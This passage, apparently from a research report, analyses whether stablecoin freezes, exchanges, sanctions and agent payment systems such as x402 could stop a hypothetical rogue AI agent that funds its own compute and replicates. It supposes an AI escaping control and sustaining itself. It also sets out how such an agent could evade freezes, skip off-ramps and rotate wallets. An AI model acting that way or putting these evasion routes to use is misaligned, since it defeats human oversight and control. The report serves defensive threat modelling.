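An exchange may also know who a customer is and serve them anyway, so an effective check requires acting on identities as well as collecting them. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found that a Russian who specialized in moving cryptocurrency for North Korea's weapons programme had an account at the exchange HTX, and that money from Chinese drug traffickers reached accounts at another exchange, OKX. These are individual cases and don't measure how often exchanges fail.

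### How stablecoin issuers freeze money

A stablecoin is a token that its issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The two largest are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. Both run on programs that include a blacklist. An address on the list can no longer send the issuer's tokens, as *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) explains. Tether can later lift the freeze or destroy the tokens, and it acts most often on requests from law enforcement, according to the security company BlockSec. Circle reserves the right in its terms of service to freeze USDC at blocked addresses, as *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes. The GENIUS Act, a US law of July 2025, requires the issuers it covers to be able to freeze tokens. It takes effect by January 2027.

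Stablecoin issuers now freeze addresses routinely. In 2021, Tether's blacklist on the Ethereum blockchain had 449 addresses. Between 2023 and 2025, Tether froze $3.29 billion at 7,268 addresses, or between six and seven a day, according to AMLBot's *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*. Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses over the same period. AMLBot sells compliance software and has an interest in the subject, but anyone can check the counts on the public blockchain.

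The fastest freezes take minutes. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.36 billion from Binance, a large exchange. Tether froze $971 million of it 37 minutes after the main sweep, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later, according to figures from the analysis company TRM Labs reported in Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Chowdhary's *How Binance, Tether and Circle froze $2.3 billion in an hour* (2026) reports that the two issuers had frozen more than $2.3 billion within an hour of the alarm.

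In all, companies stopped about 42% of the stolen money. Several weeks after the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025, they had frozen only about 3%. Novaknown attributes the difference to what the thieves took, which at Bybit was almost all ether. The Binance thieves, who are probably North Korean, evidently agreed, because they bought ether with about $325 million of USDT at more than 10% above the market price. They still held about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether afterwards.

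Issuers freeze other addresses more slowly or not at all. Range's *Onchain enforcement* found that issuers had frozen 32 of 88 stablecoin addresses under US sanctions. They froze most of the 32 within a day, but a few took months or years. Some freezes come too late to catch much. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (2026) found that about 20% of 1,990 frozen USDT addresses and 24% of 123 frozen USDC addresses were empty or held less than $1,000 when the freeze took effect.

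A rogue agent would be a harder target than a thief. After a large theft, the victim raises the alarm and investigators can follow the money from a known starting point, but an agent that sells lawful work leaves no victim and its wallet looks like any other. The sums are also small. The average USDT address in AMLBot's figures held about $450,000, while a week on an eight-GPU server costs about $4,000. Issuers would have to look for such wallets themselves. According to the Korean article *Tether, Tron and Chainalysis to Freeze Criminal USDT Pre-emptively* (Chae, 2026), Tether, the Tron blockchain and the analysis company Chainalysis launched a task force in November 2026 to freeze criminal funds without waiting for a report. The task force has no verified results yet.

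Freezes could still hurt agents with thin margins. Suppose an issuer freezes an agent's wallet once every ten weeks on average, and each freeze takes two weeks' running costs. The losses add 20% to the agent's costs, so an agent that earns only 10% more than it spends would run out of money. If all copies of an agent share one wallet, a single freeze could stop them all. But an agent that keeps its savings in bitcoin or ether loses little to a freeze, and it wouldn't lose 10% in the exchange, as the thieves did, because exchanging a few thousand dollars does not move the market.

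Issuers also have to be careful about whose money they freeze. A trading platform may pool many users' tokens at one address. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that blacklisting that address would affect all of those users, including those whose money was clean.

### Whether exchanges are the remaining chokepoint

If wallets require no identification and issuers can freeze only some coins, exchanges may be the last place to stop a rogue agent's money. But the evidence for this comes from criminals, most of whom eventually want ordinary money, which a rogue agent may not need.

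Criminals' cryptocurrency cash-outs are quite concentrated. Huang and colleagues, in *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018), traced more than $16 million in likely ransom payments from 19,750 potential victims over two years. Many of the ransomware operators cashed out through one exchange, BTC-e, which US authorities shut down in 2017. Chainalysis later found that, across all types of crime, five services received about 72% of the illicit cryptocurrency sent to off-ramps in 2023.

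But these services may have substitutes. BTC-e was popular partly because it asked customers for so little information. TRM Labs found that North Korean hackers have outsourced cashing out to a network of Chinese underground brokers, according to Crowdfund Insider's *N Korea ‘Behind’ Over Half of 2025's $2.7bn Crypto Theft*. A broker may still use an exchange, but the exchange then deals with the broker instead of the thief.

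A more basic objection is that AI agents may never need an off-ramp, a service that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A ransomware gang needs ordinary money to buy cars and flats, but an agent that earns cryptocurrency can spend all of it renting GPUs from a supplier that accepts it. Suppose that only 20% of an agent's copies depend on cashing out, and that the five leading services handle 72% of those conversions. Even if all five refused every rogue agent and no agent found a substitute, only about 14% of new copies would fail to start. A reproduction number of 1.5 would fall to about 1.3.

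A compute supplier usually has to convert its cryptocurrency into ordinary money to pay for electricity, buildings and chips. To the exchange, this looks like a company selling its ordinary revenue. If the supplier cashes out $5 million a month and rogue agents paid $50,000 of it, 99% of the money is lawful, and the exchange can't identify the rest. The exchange could instead require the supplier to check its own customers and threaten to close its account if it didn't. Card networks put similar pressure on banks that process payments for counterfeit goods. This could be effective, since a few large exchanges may serve many suppliers. It is less promising for token-based GPU networks, where thousands of machine owners may each cash out small amounts under their own names.

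If suppliers could also pay their own suppliers in cryptocurrency, the conversion to ordinary money would happen further up the supply chain. Xu proposes this, with agents buying computing and energy directly from producers in what he calls closed loops. Such an economy hardly exists today, and chip makers and tax offices still want ordinary money. Exchanges are therefore a chokepoint for much of the compute industry, but only an indirect one for the agents that rent from it.

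### Garantex and Tornado Cash

Cryptocurrency users responded differently to American sanctions on two services. The Treasury sanctioned Garantex, an exchange that operated mainly from Russia, in April 2022, and Tornado Cash that August. By Chainalysis's figures, the money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the following 30 days. The flow into Garantex roughly doubled within six months. A likely reason is that most of Garantex's customers were in Russia, where American sanctions have no legal force and had made other exchanges harder to use.

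In March 2025, American, German and Finnish authorities seized the websites and servers of the cryptocurrency exchange Garantex. Tether froze about $28 million of USDT in Garantex's wallets, and the exchange suspended its services. The frozen sum was about 0.03% of the $96 billion that, according to the US Justice Department, Garantex had processed since 2019. But an exchange needs a working balance to pay its customers, so a freeze can stop it without catching most of the money that passes through.

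Garantex's business soon moved to a new exchange, Grinex, which its founders had registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, three months before the seizure. According to the Treasury, Garantex's employees created Grinex and moved customers' deposits there, and it had handled billions of dollars by August 2025, when the Treasury sanctioned it too. Customers recovered frozen funds through A7A5, a stablecoin tied to the Russian ruble. The move therefore replaced the stablecoin issuer as well as the exchange, and the new issuer is unlikely to act on American requests. An interdiction model would predict these replacements from an adversary who expects the defender's first move.

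Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that pools coins so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. Its core programs run on the Ethereum blockchain and nobody can change them or switch them off, so there was no operator to harden. The sanctions affected the people and companies around it. Circle froze the USDC at the sanctioned addresses, while Tether waited for a request from law enforcement.

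Ethereum's own infrastructure enforced the sanctions unreliably. *SoK: MEV Countermeasures* (2022) examined four relays, which pass new blocks of transactions to the network. All four claimed to comply, but only Flashbots had kept out every sanctioned transaction before November 8, 2022. When the Treasury updated its list that day, none of the four adapted promptly. A transaction blocked by one relay can wait for another that will accept it, so checks at this level only delay transactions unless nearly all relays apply them.

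The legal basis for the sanctions was fragile too. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property that the Treasury could block, and in March 2025 the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list. Rules written for companies and their owners remain difficult to apply to self-running software, and the same would be true for a self-sovereign agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore suggests attaching legal obligations to an agent's assets, for instance by making its funds open to seizure. That would work for money at a bank or in a stablecoin whose issuer cooperates, but much less well for bitcoin.

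### Payment systems built for agents

Since 2025, technology and payment companies have introduced several systems that let an AI agent pay without a person at the checkout. These systems differ considerably in how much they reveal about who is behind a payment.

| System | Introduced by | Identity behind a payment |
|---|---|---|
| x402 | Coinbase | A wallet address |
| AP2 | Google | Proof that a user authorized the purchase |
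| ACP | OpenAI and Stripe | A user buying through an AI assistant |
| MPP | Stripe and Tempo | Depends on the method, which can be a stablecoin or ordinary money |
| Visa's card-based version of MPP | Visa | A cardholder known to the bank that issued the card |

The x402 protocol, named after the web status code 402 ("Payment Required"), lets an AI agent pay a website for something, such as a database record or an answer from an AI model. The site responds to the agent's request with a price, and the agent's wallet signs an authorization. A company called a facilitator then checks the authorization, submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. Coinbase, an American exchange, launched x402 in May 2025. A foundation with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google, has looked after it since July 2026, according to *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón,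 2026).

Chainalysis counted more than 138 million x402 payments by the third quarter of 2026 on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped to create. Most were for less than ten cents. However, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, traced 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, and found that about 85% went from a wallet to itself or stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some of these transfers may be a platform's internal bookkeeping rather than fakery. Payments to independent sellers were worth between $188,000, the amount that demonstrably reached a known service, and $20.3 million.

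Even payments to real sellers may come from ordinary scripts. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) estimated that AI agents accounted for 0.6% to 7.5% of the $25.6 million in likely commerce since May 2025, or about $150,000 to $1.9 million. The lower figure may be too low because the test excluded agents that always pay the same price. Hodge estimates that the agents spend $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which would rent one eight-GPU server for 9 to 19 days. As of September 2026, agents were not spending enough through x402 to support a population of large models.

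Hodge describes x402 as the most widely adopted of the first four systems in the table, and it is the only one whose full volume is public. The card versions are at an earlier stage. When the data company Dune described Visa's tool for letting agents pay by card, it was in beta and more than 20 European banks were testing it. Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in 2025, also ties a registered agent to a cardholder. Amazon and JPMorgan have been blocking agents that can already pay, according to *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026).

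Payment systems based on cards or on a user's authorization add a checkpoint by linking the agent to a person whom a bank or platform already knows. The card issuer can also stop the agent's spending. Amazon's cloud business offers comparable controls for x402. It lets customers' agents pay in USDC, crypto.news reports, and has added limits on how much they can spend and for how long, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026). An agent running under a customer's account would have to stay within those limits.

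FintecDaily's *After 138 Million On-Chain Payments, What Are AI Agents Buying?* (2026) points out that a buyer using plain x402 needs no account and no human approval. It also reports that answers from AI models are the largest category of purchase. An agent could therefore buy its reasoning from a model one query at a time, without passing the identity check that a cloud account might involve. It would still depend on the seller, which runs the model and can refuse to answer. But a seller that knows only a wallet address can't easily recognize an agent that returns with a new one.

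x402 creates two possible chokepoints of its own. One is Circle, the issuer of USDC, which accounted for 99.6% of the value moved in Hodge's data. The Bitcoin publication TFTC complains that Circle and Coinbase are trusted parties in every supposedly permissionless payment on Base. That dependence is an advantage for defenders, but it may not last, because x402 can also carry other tokens and a wave of freezes would give sellers and agents a reason to switch.

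The facilitator is the other possible point of control. One facilitator dominates on each of the two blockchains that Ling and colleagues studied, and it could screen every payment it handles. But they identified 30 facilitators on Base, and replacing one would be cheap, since network fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $356,000, or a quarter of a cent each. The dominant facilitator is thus a hub with many potential substitutes, much like a large cloud provider.

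Timing is also a problem. In the third quarter of 2026, the median new x402 wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, about half the time Tether took to freeze the first of the Binance money. Hodge adds that agents' payments are too small to trigger rules based on value, while their number exceeds almost any limit meant for people. Controls that rely on a person to review a payment have no opportunity to stop it.

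For now, most of these wallets have a person behind them. Developers typically fill an agent's wallet and top it up, and around 90% of the active wallets that Chainalysis examined received another deposit within 30 days. Those deposits can help investigators because they may come from an exchange that knows the developer's name. Ling and colleagues also used shared funding sources to link wallets to one another, which could help a defender recognize many small wallets as one population. But a shared source doesn't prove a single owner. Lawful platforms often fund thousands of customers' agents from one account, so freezing everything linked to that account could cut off all of them.
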